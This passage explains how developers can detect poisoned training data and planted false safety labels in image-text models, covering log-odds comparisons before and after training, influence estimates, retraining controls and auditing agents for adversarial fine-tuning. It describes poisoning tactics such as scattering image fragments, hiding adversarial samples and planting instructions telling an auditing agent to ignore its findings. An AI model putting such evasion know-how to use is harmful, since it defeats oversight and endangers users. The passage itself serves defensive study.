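If the supposedly clean data contains poison, the repair can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues explain that CleanCLIP's training on images alone can lead the model to represent images with the same trigger similarly, which makes it easier to link them to the false caption. Undetected fragments could cause a similar problem. The retailer in the earlier example could use the 35,000 pairs its own staff produced, but the company pretraining on web data has no comparable set.

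The developer could also repair a false safety label more directly, by training the model on complete violent pictures with the correct label, "unsafe". This would probably correct the answers for those pictures, but the model might still link a picture outside the repair set to the false label. The developer should therefore keep some pictures out of the repair and use them only for testing.

### Comparing the model before and after training

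To test for a planted safety label, the developer saves a copy of the model before training and compares it with the finished model. The test set should contain complete pictures that the model should call unsafe, with a written description of each. Both versions label every picture and, separately, every description. The developer records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" and a sample of ordinary answers.

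Suppose that for one violent picture, the probability of "safe" rises from 0.02 to 0.30, and "unsafe" is the only other answer. The top answer is still "unsafe", with a probability of 0.70, so a test that records only the top answer would show no change. Log-odds make the change easier to see:

log-odds = ln [ p / (1 − p) ]

before training: ln (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ −3.9

after training: ln (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ −0.8

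The difference before rounding is 3.0, so the odds of "safe" have become 21 times as high. If the model can also give other answers, the developer should use ln [ P("safe") / P("unsafe") ] instead.

Sampling would also reveal this change, because about 6 of 20 sampled answers would be "safe". But if the probability of "safe" had risen from 0.001 to 0.021, the log-odds would have risen by the same 3.0, and there would be about a 65% chance that none of the 20 answers was "safe".

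A shift of 3.0 doesn't prove poisoning, because the retailer's data may contain many more "safe" labels than "unsafe" ones, and training on it could make the model favour "safe" for every picture. As a control, the retailer can train a second model on only the 35,000 staff pairs. If that model's log-odds also rise by about 3, the sellers' pictures are probably not the cause. If they rise by only 0.2, the retailer should examine the sellers' pictures more closely. It should repeat both runs, because results can vary by chance. It should also test the exact version it plans to release.

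A normal result on the descriptions does not rule out planted answers, because they appear more reliably with pictures. A shift on the descriptions is more serious in one respect, because the false label can then appear even without a picture.

### Finding the samples responsible

Once the test reveals a changed answer, the developer can look for the training samples that caused it. A common approach is to estimate how one training step on a sample would affect that answer. If f is the log-odds of "safe" for the test picture, Lᵢ is the training loss on sample i, and η is the size of a training step, then

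change in f ≈ −η ∇f · ∇Lᵢ

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of numbers describing how a quantity changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly. A positive result means training on sample i would make "safe" more likely for that picture.

For fragments, the total over a group is more informative than the value for one sample. Suppose that each of a picture's 58 surviving tiles raises the log-odds by 0.05, while ordinary samples raise or lower them by 0.05 at random. One tile would be indistinguishable from an ordinary sample. The 58 tiles together would add 58 × 0.05 = 2.9, whereas an ordinary group of that size would typically add or subtract about 0.05 × √58 ≈ 0.4. The developer must first group the samples, for example by contributor, and should compare groups with similar labels, since any sample labelled "safe" may push the model slightly towards that word.

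Li and colleagues calculated similar estimates for up to 512 poisoned and 512 clean samples per attack to check whether TraceGuard's features matched the samples' influence on training. They used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to define the behaviour. The match was closest for BadCLIP, where two features had a correlation of 0.76 with the estimates. For a backdoor in an image-retrieval model, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.26, although removing the samples that TraceGuard selected stopped that attack almost completely. Estimates based on a single training step may therefore miss some of what makes a group effective. Li and colleagues also point to 2022 work on "poison forensics" by Shan and colleagues, which traces attacks through their effects on a model's parameters.

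The developer can check a suspected group by removing it and training again. As a control, the developer should also train a model without a random group of the same size. In Li and colleagues' tests, the BadCLIP attack succeeded 67% of the time with no removal and 58% after random removal. It succeeded 0.06% of the time after removal of the samples TraceGuard identified, the same rate as after removal of every poisoned sample.

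One retrained model may not be enough to tell whether removing training samples has eliminated a backdoor. After random removal, the backdoor in the image-retrieval model succeeded 28% of the time on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Someone who saw only one run could easily have concluded that a useless removal had worked.

Most companies that fine-tune can afford to retrain. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, paid an average of $120 per fine-tuning job on OpenAI's text models. But a company that finds poison in its pretraining data may have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of its work, and any fine-tuning that followed.

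### When the target is unknown

The before-and-after comparison covers only the pictures and labels in the test. A set of violent scenes would not reveal a false label on a sexual picture, and a test that uses only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would not reveal an invented code. Even a test on the right category may miss a false label if the model doesn't apply it to similar scenes. The developer would then need the poisoner's own picture or a description of it.

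Guessing a code is impractical because there are about 60 million combinations of five letters and digits. The developer can instead collect unusual texts that accompany several different images in the training data, then check whether the finished model has started to favour any of them. Methods such as BDetCLIP are unlikely to help with fragments, because they look for triggers in the pictures that users submit and fragments need no trigger.

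An auditing agent automates this search for clues in the data. It is a language model that can use tools to investigate another model. Egler and colleagues gave theirs, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the fine-tuning data and the model from before and after training. With its six tools, it could

- read individual training samples
- obtain a summary of the whole data set
- put the same question to both models
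- run a standard test of 330 harmful requests
- adapt that test to a suspected attack
- write and run computer code

At the end of the audit, the agent gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

The researchers tested the auditing agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all six tools and a threshold allowing a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks. Ordinary moderation did much worse. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged no samples in most of the attack data sets. In one set that hid 1% adversarial samples among ordinary data, it flagged only ordinary samples.

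The detection rate is uncertain because the harmless jobs produced only 100 audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that one, detection fell to 6.2%. The harmless audits also covered only five data sets. Some of them scored high because even innocent fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal to answer harmful requests.

More tools did not always help. An agent that could only read samples, question the models and adapt the standard test detected 45.3% of attacks without a false alarm. Repeating the audit also helped. An agent that could only read samples and question the models caught 5.6% of attacks without a false alarm, while another agent that reviewed ten such audits and then investigated further caught 49.4%. Each of these simple audits cost about $1, so the ten under review would cost about $10, much less than the average fine-tuning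 job.

A provider would still get many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, an agent that flags 56.2% of malicious jobs and 1% of harmless ones would catch about 56 attacks and flag 999 harmless jobs. Attackers might also adapt by including instructions for the agent to ignore what it finds. The researchers tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker could succeed.

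Egler and colleagues tested only text models, but their results suggest that fragments would be hard to detect. The agent did worst on number sequences from a misaligned model, where the samples contained no readable sign of the attack. The summary tool, which helped it find the hidden 1%, works through the data in blocks of 100 samples. The 58 surviving tiles of one picture would be scattered through the retailer's 50,000 pairs, so only about one block in nine would contain any.

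Sorting the data by contributor and label before the audit would put more of those tiles in the same block. An agent that can process images could then look at them together, guess what the complete scene shows and describe it in writing. It could run the before-and-after test without the original picture by asking both versions of the model to label that description.
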